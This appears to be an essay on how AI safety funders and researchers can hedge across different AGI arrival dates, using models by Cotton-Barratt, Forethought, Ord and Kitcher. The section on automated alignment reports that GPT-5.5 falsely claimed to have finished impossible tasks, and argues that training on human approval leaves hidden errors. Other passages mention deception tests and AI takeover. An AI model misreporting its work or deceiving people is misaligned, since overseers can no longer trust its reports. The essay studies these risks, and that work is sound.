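A funder doesn't need to get the shares exactly right. With logarithmic returns, dividing the money equally between the three scenarios does as much good as the best division would with a 4% smaller budget. Neglecting scenarios wastes much more money. Spending 90% on early arrival and 5% on each of the others does only as much good as the best division would with a 45% smaller budget.

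The logarithmic rule can mislead in extreme cases. A funder who follows it gives some money to every scenario in which research could help, however unlikely, because the formula assigns infinite value to the first dollar. But a very small grant may achieve nothing. If a useful laboratory costs at least $20 million, a funder with $30 million should build one rather than pay for half of one in each of three scenarios.

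A scenario where the research would be useless should get no effort, however likely it is. Ana thinks there is a 95% chance of a future without human-level AI. That is a reason for her to put less effort into controlling such AI, but it doesn't affect how she should divide that effort between scenarios where it arrives early and scenarios where it arrives late.

### Counting work that nobody has done yet

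The proportional rule divides a single budget. But only people working now can help if AI arrives early, whereas if it arrives late, new people will also have worked on the problem with newly raised money. Cotton-Barratt built two models to compare a little extra work on each case, defining "soon" as within 20 years of 2015 and "later" as the 50 years after that.

One model counts only the direct value of the work:

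value of work for soon / value of work for later = (p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S)

The first term is the ratio of the two scenarios' probabilities. Cotton-Barratt set it at 0.22, treating AI as about a fifth as likely to arrive soon as later.

The second term compares how relevant today's work would be in each scenario. People can usually see more clearly what will matter in ten years than in fifty, so Cotton-Barratt set this term at 1.5 in favour of the sooner scenario.

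The third term is the total work that the later-arrival problem will have received by the time its answer is needed, divided by the same total for the early-arrival problem. The later total is the numerator because, with logarithmic returns, an extra unit of work is worth less when the total is larger. Cotton-Barratt put this ratio at 10. Multiplying the three terms gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on early arrival is about 3.3 times as valuable as extra work on later arrival.

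The other model assumes that work attracts more work. A researcher who writes a good paper may draw in students, who later draw in students of their own. If the field grows exponentially in this way, someone who increases the total by 1% today will also have increased it by 1% in 40 years' time. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1% adds the same chance of success whether the total is large or small, so the length of the wait no longer matters. What does matter is how large a percentage one unit of work represents today, which depends on the work people have already done, h:

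value of work for soon / value of work for later = (p_S / p_L) × (h_L / h_S)

Cotton-Barratt estimated that the later problem had so far received three times as much work as the earlier one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so on these figures work for late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable as work for early arrival.

The models give different answers because they treat future growth differently. In the direct-value model, a unit of work done today remains one unit while the total grows, so it makes little difference to a problem that will receive a great deal of work. In the growth model, today's unit grows as fast as the total, so its share never shrinks. The relevance term also disappears, because the growth model counts only the later work that today's work attracts.

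Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two, and thought that the assumption of unlimited exponential growth was probably unrealistic and favoured work for late arrival. Such work is still valuable mainly because it brings in more people, so a funder should choose projects that are likely to do that. Training programmes and introductory textbooks are likely to bring in more people than a narrow technical result.

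The inputs were rough guesses by researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt worked. Eight people estimated the ratio of probabilities after a discussion, and each of the other ratios came from five estimates. Cotton-Barratt used the medians, but the estimates varied widely. In the direct-value model, estimates of the third term ran from 1.4 to 30. Combining the lowest estimate for each term gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153.

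The estimates also date from a time when, as Cotton-Barratt wrote, almost everyone thought late arrival much more likely. Some experts now expect the opposite. Paul Christiano expects much faster progress within a year or two, according to Christiano and Wiblin. A planner who now thinks arrival before 2035 is as likely as arrival in the following 50 years would replace 0.22 with 1. If nothing else changed, the direct-value model would give 15 and the growth model 3.

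But much safety research is now about current systems, and that work helps most if AI arrives soon. If early arrival has received three times as much work as late arrival, the growth model gives 0.33 even with equal probabilities. The formulas are still useful, but they need new inputs.

Cotton-Barratt's most durable conclusion may be that neither kind of work was hundreds of times better than the other. An unusually good project for one scenario can therefore easily be better than an ordinary project for the scenario that the funder's estimates favour.

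### Different people, different dates

People's skills and aims may also affect which scenario gives them the most leverage. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) considers three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

If full automation happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will probably achieve it, and AI will then improve very quickly in a world much like the present one. By 2035, governments and firms will have had years to get used to AI, and China may have taken the lead. By 2045, Forethought thinks China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead. It also expects AI to improve more slowly after full automation, which could give people time to use human-level AI for safety work.

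Some projects make sense only if strong AI arrives at certain times. Teaching school pupils about AI safety can do little to help if strong AI arrives by 2027, and a politician elected to a junior office needs years to reach a more powerful one. A detailed plan for using today's safety techniques is most valuable if strong AI arrives soon.

Forethought also separates two ways to improve the future. Let *q* be the chance that people avoid an AI takeover, and *V* the value of the future if they do. If a future after a takeover has no value, the expected value is *qV*. Someone who raises *q* by a small amount Δq adds

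Δq × V

which Forethought calls takeover impact. Someone who improves the future that follows, for example by making it harder for a small group to seize power with AI's help, raises *V* by ΔV and adds

q × ΔV

which it calls trajectory impact. Preventing a takeover is worth less if a dictator then controls the world, and preventing dictatorship achieves nothing if AI takes over anyway. People should therefore consider how likely others are to solve the problems they aren't working on.

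Two contributors, Mia and Will, each estimated *V* by multiplying four probabilities. These were the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes such as a pandemic or a great war, giving power to enough people with good values, and avoiding serious mistakes when people reflect on their values or try to reconcile them.

| Value of the future without a takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
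|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Will | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Mia and Will both preferred 2035. A very early date makes it more likely that a few people will seize power, and a late one gives authoritarian governments more influence. By Mia's figures, preventing a takeover is worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027, and by Will's it is worth 54% more. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do better to focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that scenario.

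Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately may well meet this condition. If AI arrives soon, skilled people will be scarce, and there will be little time to train more.

It advises funders to aim closer to 2035, because organisations could not usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. Waiting longer would give funders time to build new organisations. Funders might also pay for many AI systems to do safety research, which would avoid the slow work of recruiting and training people.

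For people who want to improve the future if there is no takeover, Forethought tentatively suggests focusing on the 2045 scenario, because it thinks a takeover is less likely if AI develops slowly. But these people may have less influence by then. Many safety researchers now work at or with the leading companies, and would find it harder to reach the people in charge of a government project, especially one in China.

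### How well does this advice hold up?

Forethought compares leverage but deliberately leaves out how likely each date is, so a planner has to factor in those likelihoods before choosing. Someone who thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027 should aim at 2027 only if they could reduce the risk about 2.6 to 3.1 times as much in that scenario as in the 2035 one.

Mia and Will don't put much trust in their own figures. They write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made 2027 look best. The arithmetic also seems to contain an error, because Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting this reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to 75%.

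The assumptions about China are clearly open to criticism. Mia puts the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China gains a decisive advantage. For the United States, she puts it at 22% in 2027, 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045. If China's figures were the same as America's, 2035 would still be worth 60% more than 2045. Most of the remaining difference comes from guesses about whether people will have good values and reflect on them well, and nobody can reliably estimate either.

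Another assumption is that only a nearly ideal future counts. Many planners want only to prevent a catastrophe, and would accept an ordinary future in which humanity survives and remains free. For someone who cares only about survival, the relevant figure is Mia's estimate of the chance of avoiding other catastrophes, which is 97% for 2027, 96% for 2035 and 95% for 2045. Preventing a takeover is then almost equally valuable at every date, which removes Forethought's main reason for preferring 2035 to 2027. Its separate point about how quickly funders can spend money still applies.

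Forethought also suggests that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, could keep growing by 10% to 25% a year. Over the eight years from 2027 to 2035, that would multiply its resources by 2.1 to 6. But if governments and companies also spend more on safety in those years, the community's money may achieve less.

The 2027 scenario is also less practical than it was when Forethought wrote about it. As of December 2026, it is about a year away, so a researcher who needs six months to get started would miss half the remaining time.

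In a comment that Rob Wiblin reads aloud in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes the opposite case, that most people should focus on scenarios where AI arrives early. Greenblatt gives full automation of AI research about a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also expects work aimed at early arrival to remain fairly useful if AI comes later.

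That second point can matter a lot. In the example with three scenarios, suppose work for early arrival is still worth half a unit if AI arrives in the middle or late period. Its expected value rises from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.95. Work that takes until 2040 to finish can't help in the same way if AI arrives in 2028. But some early work won't transfer at all, such as a method that relies on a feature of today's models that their successors lack.

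### Choosing without agreed probabilities

If members of a grants committee can't agree on a probability for each scenario, they can use rules proposed by decision theorists that don't require one. One rule is to choose the plan with the best worst case. Another is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between what a plan achieves in a scenario and what the best plan for that scenario would have achieved. A third is to decide what result would be good enough and choose the plan that achieves it in the most scenarios.

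This example compares four plans using invented payoffs. "Rush" spends all the money on controlling today's systems, and "Build" spends it all on training people and founding institutes. "Split" divides the money between those two uses, and "Common" funds only research that would be equally useful at any date.

| Plan | Early (0.3) | Middle (0.4) | Late (0.3) | Expected value | Worst case | Largest regret |
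|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 100 | 20 | 10 | 41 | 10 | 90 |
| Build | 0 | 60 | 100 | 54 | 0 | 100 |
| Split | 55 | 45 | 60 | 52.5 | 45 | 45 |
| Common | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Build has the highest expected value, Common has the best worst case, and Split has the smallest maximum regret. The best plan under the "good enough" rule depends on the standard. If the standard is 50, Common meets it in all three scenarios. If it is 60, Build meets it in two and no other plan meets it in more than one.

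Ignoring probabilities can lead to bad choices. A committee that looked only at the worst case would choose Common, with a payoff of 50, over Build, with a payoff of 100, even if it were 99% sure that AI would arrive late. The result also depends on which scenarios the committee lists. If someone added a scenario in which AI arrives next week and every plan achieves nothing, all four plans would have the same worst case.

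A stranger weakness of the regret rule is that adding a plan it rejects can change which of the other plans it selects. Suppose someone proposes a fifth plan with payoffs of −10, 0 and 170. Its largest regret is 110, so the rule rejects it. But the plan raises the best possible payoff under late arrival to 170, which raises Split's largest regret from 45 to 110. Build's remains at 100, so the committee would switch from Split to Build.

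Expected value has the opposite problem, because small changes in probability can change which plan is best. If the chance of early arrival rises above 32%, and the other two scenarios keep their relative proportions, Split becomes the best plan, but few people can distinguish a 30% chance from a 32% chance. Above 44%, Rush becomes the best plan.

A committee can deal with this by checking each plan across the range of probabilities its members find believable. If they put the chance of early arrival between 20% and 50%, Split's expected value is at most 16% below the best plan's, compared with up to 33% for Build and 47% for Rush. Split is therefore a reasonable compromise for people who cannot agree, even though it isn't the best plan on the original figures.

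Toby Ord, who recommends wide probability distributions, told 80,000 Hours that people give too much weight to the regret they expect to feel. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord estimates a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive first. An author would feel terrible if it arrived just before publication, but the risk reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth, and the book may still be much better than anything the author could do more quickly.

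This objection applies more to the feeling of regret than to the formal rule. Suppose the book would be worth 100 if AI arrives after it comes out and nothing if AI arrives first, while a quick project would be worth 30 either way. Choosing the book risks a regret of 30 and choosing the quick project risks 70, so the regret rule favours the book, as Ord does. People may still avoid the book because a useless manuscript is easier to imagine than the good an unwritten book would have done.

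Fear of regret can also discourage people from preparing for early arrival. Cotton-Barratt observed in 2015 that it is hard to ask someone to spend 20 years on a danger that will probably never appear. If it never appeared, people would later say the chance had always been close to zero, even if 1% had been a sensible estimate.

### Investing for early arrival

A funder can also hedge by investing its unspent money in assets that should rise in value if AI advances quickly, such as shares in AI companies and chip makers. If strong AI comes early, the funder will then have more money to spend on safety.

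Suppose a fund has $100 million, and an ordinary portfolio would turn it into $130 million whatever happens with AI. AI shares would turn it into $200 million if AI comes early, which has a 30% chance, and leave it at $100 million otherwise. The expected amount is $130 million in both cases. If a dollar does twice as much good when AI comes early, the expected benefits are:

Ordinary portfolio: 0.3 × 2 × 130 + 0.7 × 130 = 169

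AI shares: 0.3 × 2 × 200 + 0.7 × 100 = 190

The AI shares do 12% more good. But if a dollar does only half as much good when AI comes early, the ordinary portfolio does more good, by 110.5 to 100. The hedge makes sense only if money does more good in the scenario where the shares do well.

Forethought's analysis gives reasons to doubt that funders should buy shares in leading AI companies as a hedge against AI arriving early. If AI arrives by 2027, Forethought expects a shortage of skilled people, not of money, partly because it expects the AI safety community's existing investments in those companies to make the community fairly rich. A funder whose donors own such shares already has much of the hedge. If AI arrives later, a slump or new competitors could reduce the value of today's leading companies, leaving funders poorer when Forethought thinks their money would do the most good.

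Share prices may also not rise with AI progress. If investors already expect rapid progress, it may not raise prices much when it comes. The profits could go to a company whose shares the public can't buy, or a government could take control of the leading laboratory. Even a large gain is useless if it comes too late to spend.

An investor who borrows to make a concentrated bet on AI can be right about the technology and still have to sell at a loss. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that AGI was plausible by 2027, started a hedge fund called Situational Awareness. Shapira (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH*, discusses the fund's collapse in July, when it faced a margin call (a lender's demand for more cash or collateral). Its assets fell to $10 billion, although the wider stock market was calm and AI was advancing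 quickly. A charity that held a mix of AI shares without borrowing would not face margin calls, though it could still lose a lot of money.

Owning AI shares also gives a safety funder a conflict of interest. Its staff might find it harder to support a slowdown in AI development that could improve safety but lower the value of the funder's investments. Buying shares may also make it slightly easier for AI companies to raise money, although one charity's purchases would hardly affect a very large company.

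The hedge makes most sense for a funder that has little money invested in AI and has projects it can expand quickly. For example, a laboratory with a queue of safety experiments could use a sudden gain to buy computing power within weeks, while founding a new institute would take too long.

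## What should be done now, and what can wait?

A funder who has divided a budget between early and late arrival of strong AI still has to choose which projects to start this year. Some research is worth more if done after people know what kind of system they are dealing with, while other research achieves almost nothing unless it starts long before its results are needed.

### Five effects of timing

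Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), describes five ways in which the value of work depends on when people do it. (Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.)

Nearsightedness is a reason to leave work until later, because people see distant problems less clearly than near ones and so are more likely to work on the wrong thing if they start early. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe. She may then learn that policy mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. She could not have known this when she started, but the same ten years of work would have achieved more later.

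Course setting, which means checking whether a whole effort is heading in the right direction, is more valuable when done early. If a movement is training specialists in one danger when it needs people with general skills, it will train more people with the wrong skills every year it delays this check.

Self-improvement is also better done early, because a lasting gain in ability is worth more the longer it can be used. A student who takes a degree at 20 can use it for a whole career. An organisation that becomes more efficient, or less likely to collapse, benefits in the same way.

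Work on growth should also come early, because it produces more money or people later. Ord thinks an hour of recruiting at the start of a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Growth slows once the people who are easiest to interest have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

Serial depth is the number of stages that have to happen one after another. Builders cannot start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before they finish the ninth, however many builders there are. Research that needs many such stages has to start early, as Max Tegmark argues. Ord was least sure about this effect. The business examples he knew of had delays of a couple of years at most.

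Timing could greatly affect the value of the work. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that early work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much as later work of the same kind. These were guesses that assumed most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He therefore recommended about a decade of mostly growth, training and course setting, with more direct research in later decades.

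That decade ended in 2024, and Ord's median date for transformative AI is now 2038, so the same reasoning supports much more direct research today. Resources also have less time to grow. Money that earns 3% a year above inflation takes 23 years to double, but gains only 9% in three years. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem, at least for researchers who can experiment on powerful models instead of imagining them.

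Even in 2014, Ord thought some direct research was worth doing early. It can show whether a danger is real, make the subject respectable to academics and give a new movement a shared focus.

### What is it worth to wait and learn?

The value of information is the gain in expected value from learning something before choosing. Suppose a funder thinks AI has a 40% chance of arriving early and a 60% chance of arriving late, and can afford only one of two projects. Project E yields 10 if AI arrives early and nothing if it arrives late. Project L yields 2 if AI arrives early and 8 if it arrives late.

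| Choice | Yield if early (40%) | Yield if late (60%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start E now | 10 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Start L now | 2 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Wait for the truth, at no cost | 10 | 8 | 8.8 |
| Wait, but delay halves E's yield | 5 | 8 | 6.8 |
| Wait, but delay leaves both projects useless if AI is early | 0 | 8 | 4.8 |

If the funder has to choose now, L is better, with an expected value of 5.6. A funder who could first learn when AI will arrive would choose E if it will be early and L if it will be late, for an expected value of 8.8, so the information is worth 3.2. Waiting is still better than choosing now if the delay halves E's yield, but not if the delay leaves both projects useless when AI arrives early.

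So waiting is worthwhile only if the evidence comes in time. Let *q* be the chance that, if AI is going to arrive early, the funder finds out while E can still deliver its full yield. Waiting is then worth 4*q* + 4.8, which is more than 5.6 if *q* is above 20%. This threshold assumes that waiting does no harm if AI arrives late. If the delay also cut L's late yield from 8 to 7, *q* would have to be above 35%.

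The evidence must also be reliable enough to justify waiting. Suppose it points to the right scenario only 80% of the time. If waiting doesn't reduce any yields, choosing after seeing the evidence is worth 7.2. If waiting halves E's yield, the value falls to 5.6, which is what the funder would get by starting L now, so the funder gains nothing by waiting for the evidence.

Sometimes a funder can pay to lose less by waiting. If a small team costing a tenth of the budget could keep E ready to expand at short notice, and yields are proportional to spending, waiting to learn the truth would be worth 0.9 × 8.8 = 7.9. This is much better than starting L at once, provided the funder learns the truth in time for the team to act on it.

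### Planning without knowing the date

In his 2026 essay recommending wide probability distributions, Ord warns planners not to wait for certainty. He expects the uncertainty to last until the events are upon us, when only crude and hurried responses would be possible. He also warns officials against picking whichever credible date they like best. If experts give a volcano a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor of the nearby town can't plan as if it won't erupt, even though that is more likely.

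Ord distinguishes hedging against the early arrival of AI from betting on it. Hedging means giving early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. Betting means relying on early arrival, so that the plan fails if AI comes later. A funder who thinks early arrival has a 30% chance is hedging if they give it 46% of the budget and betting if they give it 90%. Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge more. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging, though he admits that it is hard to see everything they are doing.

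By 2035, the United States will have held two more presidential elections, and today's leading AI companies may have failed. Ord therefore advises people who plan for strong AI to arrive that late to be less enthusiastic about work tailored to present companies and politicians. He also advises them to avoid statements that would discredit them if nothing dramatic has happened by then.

If AGI arrives late, there is time for slow projects, such as founding a research field, finishing a doctorate or writing a book. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book about existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close. He has since met many people who say the book led them to work on the largest risks. Ord chose these successes as examples, so they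 don't show how often slow projects succeed.

Ord cuts the value of a five-year book project by only a fifth to allow for AI, but the size of the cut depends on the forecast. He quotes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, with a median of 2030, under which such a project would lose more than half its value. Someone who accepts that forecast should choose the project only if it would otherwise be more than twice as good as the best quick one. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI. He adds that direct safety work is worth more now than it will be later, because fewer people are doing it now.

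### Which work depends on the date?

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much their value depends on when AI arrives. Technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international cooperation are useful whenever it arrives. They are also useful if a new kind of AI replaces the present one, because they don't depend on a particular design. Strict safety requirements in the near future make sense only if AI is coming soon, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs assumes that it is not.

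A similar sorting of research projects might look like this:

| Project | If AI arrives early | If AI arrives late | When to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for deception and dangerous abilities | Useful | Useful, with updates | Now |
| Methods that rely on features of today's models | Useful | Mostly obsolete | Now or never |
| Training new researchers | Little use | Very useful | Now, because it takes years |
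| Safety proofs for a design nobody has built | Little use | Useful if the guess is right | When the design is clearer |
| Studies of AI's effect on jobs | Useful | Useful | Collect data now and analyse effects as they appear |

Only the safety proofs clearly belong later. A project may need to start now even if its value depends on when AI arrives. It can't wait if it helps only when AI arrives early, and slow projects may need to start now even if they help only when AI arrives late.

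Sarma and colleagues also match the timing of a response to the kind of problem. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, so security measures should be triggered by what models can do in tests, before anyone sells the models. Economic measures can wait until people observe job losses, but governments have to prepare for them in advance because improving unemployment insurance takes years of legislation and administration.

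They suggest five things to watch:

- performance on reasoning problems unlike the training data
- the share of AI research that AI does
- effects on productivity
- the cost of training runs, and whether larger ones still bring improvement
- abilities that matter for national security, such as hacking

If companies spend far more on training and get little improvement, that supports people who think present methods are not enough to achieve strong AI.

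Planners should reconsider a late date especially if AI completes weeks-long software projects without help, or if more than half of AI research is automated. But Sarma and colleagues warn against responding automatically when such thresholds are crossed. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. People also disagree about whether AI has crossed a threshold. The AI system Jarred Sumner used to translate a large program did work that would take a person far longer than several weeks, but an engineer supervised it.

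A grants committee can still use a threshold to decide when to review its budget. It might agree to do this within four weeks of a named evaluator reporting that AI has completed month-long projects unaided. This doesn't commit anyone to a particular answer, but it stops the committee from relying on an old forecast out of habit. An annual review would be too slow if AI could change the situation within months.

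### Leaving work to later AI systems

Some research can wait because AI will soon do it better. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of searching for new drugs by hand. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery greatly, extra searching today matters only until that AI arrives.

The same paper describes cases in which this doesn't work. A problem may come before the AI that could solve it. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control any superintelligence that could have restored the balance of power. Opportunities can also disappear, such as the chance to influence the norms that countries are now setting for autonomous weapons. And negotiating a treaty or educating the people who will hold office when superintelligence arrives takes years, however clever the advice is.

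Whether safety research can wait depends partly on how good AI is at research. The most detailed evidence comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which separated judgement about experiments from programming skill by splitting each research task between two roles. A "Researcher" chose the experiments and interpreted the results, and a "Coder", always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the programs. The Researcher was either a human expert or an AI model, with a limit of 40 hours of computing on a single H100 (a powerful AI chip) and 120 hours overall.

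The eight tasks, all new, included choosing training data and making models resist malicious prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. They then tested 20 models, normally with six attempts at each task, and compared the computing time that the best expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

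multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

A model has a multiplier of 2 if it takes 20 hours to reach a score that an expert needs 40 hours to reach. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

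If this rate continued for another year, models would need about a sixteenth of the computing time to reach the same score. That would be a good reason to postpone expensive experiments whose results nobody needs yet. But the models' final scores, regardless of computing time, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. At that rate, waiting a year would multiply them by about 1.8. AI is getting much faster at reaching the level of a good expert, but is moving beyond it more slowly.

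Unlike most research, each task also came with a fixed problem and a quick, reliable score, so the test doesn't show whether AI can choose a problem worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the drop could be chance with so few tasks. In the transcripts they read, the strongest human experts measured how much results varied by chance, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

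None of the 540 classified AI submissions contained a truly new component. None of the human submissions did either, so this is weaker evidence against AI than it seems. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to produce a new idea.

Two other studies from 2026 tested AI on safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten faults, such as deception and flattery, in small models. They also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents because they could test and improve about 150 methods, while the people could not revise their ideas. The result still suggests that AI can already do much of the work of reducing a fault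 once someone has built a good test for it.

AI is worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for another researcher. The 60% figure is uncertain by about ten points either way because the test used only 92 pairs. The test also didn't measure whether models could pick the proposals that later succeeded.

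### Help that comes too late or that nobody can trust

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues for trying to hand even the hardest safety research to AI, because making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of work in very little time. He proposes first building AI that safely does this research as well as the best human experts. He reasons that if people could make a superintelligence safe by themselves, they could also make this weaker system safe and then use its help.

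But the help may come too late. Lermen (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects a fully automated research system by 2028. Such a system could speed up the development of dangerous AI as easily as safety research. Carlsmith thinks AI may automate work on its own abilities first, because researchers can tell at once from a test score whether a change has helped, while much safety research has no such score. A laboratory might then have the AI it needs but too little time or computing power to use it on safety. Leaving safety research to AI therefore carries the same risk as waiting for evidence, which is that the danger may come first.

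The research may also be wrong in ways that nobody notices. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that this could happen even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Developers train AI on human approval, which removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but with a superintelligence, the first sign of a mistake could be a catastrophe.

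Studies, like forecasts, can share errors. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding a dangerous system safe. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.1% if their errors are independent, but could be as high as 10% if they all rely on the same false assumption. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share assumptions.

Human researchers also make mistakes and share assumptions, and the claim that AI's errors will be harder to find is supported more by argument than by measurement. But AI systems already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 falsely said, in 29% of cases, that it had completed an impossible programming task.

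Carlsmith proposes starting with research that experiments or mathematical proofs can check, and using it to develop better ways of checking the rest. People have to prepare for this before the AI is ready, by building reliable tests, collecting examples of good and bad safety research, and learning how to find errors in work that looks convincing. They can leave more of the routine experiments to AI, especially those whose results nobody needs for a year or two.

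## Should each researcher hedge, or only the field as a whole?

A field can hedge without any of its researchers doing so, provided they specialise in different scenarios. Hedging makes sense when there is enough effort available that putting more into one scenario would bring diminishing returns, and one person can rarely put in that much. A researcher who gives a third of her time to each of three scenarios may never learn enough about any of them to be useful. But if every researcher specialises in the same scenario, nobody works on the others.

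### How many people should work on the second-best idea?

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who all want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models, and everyone agrees that X-rays give any one person the better chance. So every chemist uses X-rays, but only model-building would have worked, and they never find the structure. The group chose badly even though each chemist's choice was sensible.

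In Kitcher's simplest model, *n* people working on an approach succeed with probability

p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here *p* is the approach's chance of success with unlimited effort, and *k* measures how quickly adding people improves its chance of success. The first few people improve it the most.

Suppose ten safety researchers can work on approach A, with *p* = 0.6, or approach B, with *p* = 0.3, and *k* is ½ for both. Suppose also that the two approaches succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one of them works is then:

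| People on A | People on B | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 59.6% |
| 9 | 1 | 64.1% |
| 8 | 2 | 66.7% |
| 7 | 3 | 67.9% |
| 6 | 4 | 68.2% |
| 5 | 5 | 67.4% |
| 0 | 10 | 29.8% |

Moving one person from A to B raises the chance of success by 4.5 percentage points, because the tenth person on A was adding only about a quarter of a point. The best split is six people on A and four on B, though any split from 8–2 to 5–5 does nearly as well.

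Kitcher simplified the algebra by assuming that the two approaches cannot both succeed. With *N* people in total, the best number to put on A is then

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

which gives 5.7 in this example, so again about six. The chance of success is 83% with that split. Hedging is worth more here than with independent approaches, because no effort goes into solving the same problem twice.

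According to Kitcher's formula, a field should divide only if *kN* is greater than ln p₁ − ln p₂. Division therefore makes more sense when the field is large, the approaches respond quickly to extra people, and their prospects are similar. Small groups should concentrate on one approach. In the example with independent approaches, a group of three should all work on A, and B becomes worth starting only when a fourth person joins. A lone researcher who divided her time equally would cut her chance of success from 24% to 19%.

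Kitcher also considers two rival theories, only one of which is true. Let q₁ and q₂ be their probabilities, with q₁ the larger. If everyone works on the favourite, the field gains u₁ if it is true and loses the same amount if it is false. If the field divides, the true theory has a probability *p* of overcoming its problems, and success is worth a smaller amount, u₂. Dividing is better if

p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

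Suppose *p* is 0.5 and u₂ is 80% of u₁, so the left side is 0.4u₁. If a field gives a 60% probability to the view that present methods will lead to human-level AI, and 40% to the view that they won't, the right side is only 0.2u₁ and the field should divide its researchers between the two. If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, the right side is 0.8u₁ and everyone should work on the more probable view.

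Kitcher takes a real case from geology. In the 1920s and 1930s, physical calculations seemed to rule out any force strong enough to move continents, but a few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they did, even if du Toit was unreasonable to reject the calculations.

### Can ambition spread people out?

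Most scientists choose their own problems, and Kitcher found that even selfish scientists may divide themselves well among approaches. Suppose ten researchers can each work on approach A or approach B. Each approach that works brings a prize, and everyone who worked on it is equally likely to win. If all ten work on A, each has a 6% chance of a prize, while anyone who moves to B alone has a 12% chance. Researchers keep moving until seven are on A and three are on B, when nobody can gain by switching. The field's chance of success is then 67.9%, almost the best possible.

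Real science has a similar prize, since whoever makes a discovery first gets nearly all the credit, even if a rival was only a week behind. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that this apparently harsh rule helps distribute researchers efficiently, especially where a second success adds little to the first. Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, examines ways the rule can fail to do this.

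Safety research doesn't fit the rule very well. If one team reports that a system is safe, a second team that checks the result by a different method adds a great deal but gets little credit because it came second. Credit for being first is also a weak reason to start on a problem that may take 30 years.

Some approaches need several people before they achieve much. For these, Kitcher uses a curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off:

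p(n) = p(3x² − 2x³)

Here *x* is the number of people divided by the number needed to give the approach its full chance. Once there are enough people, *x* stays at 1.

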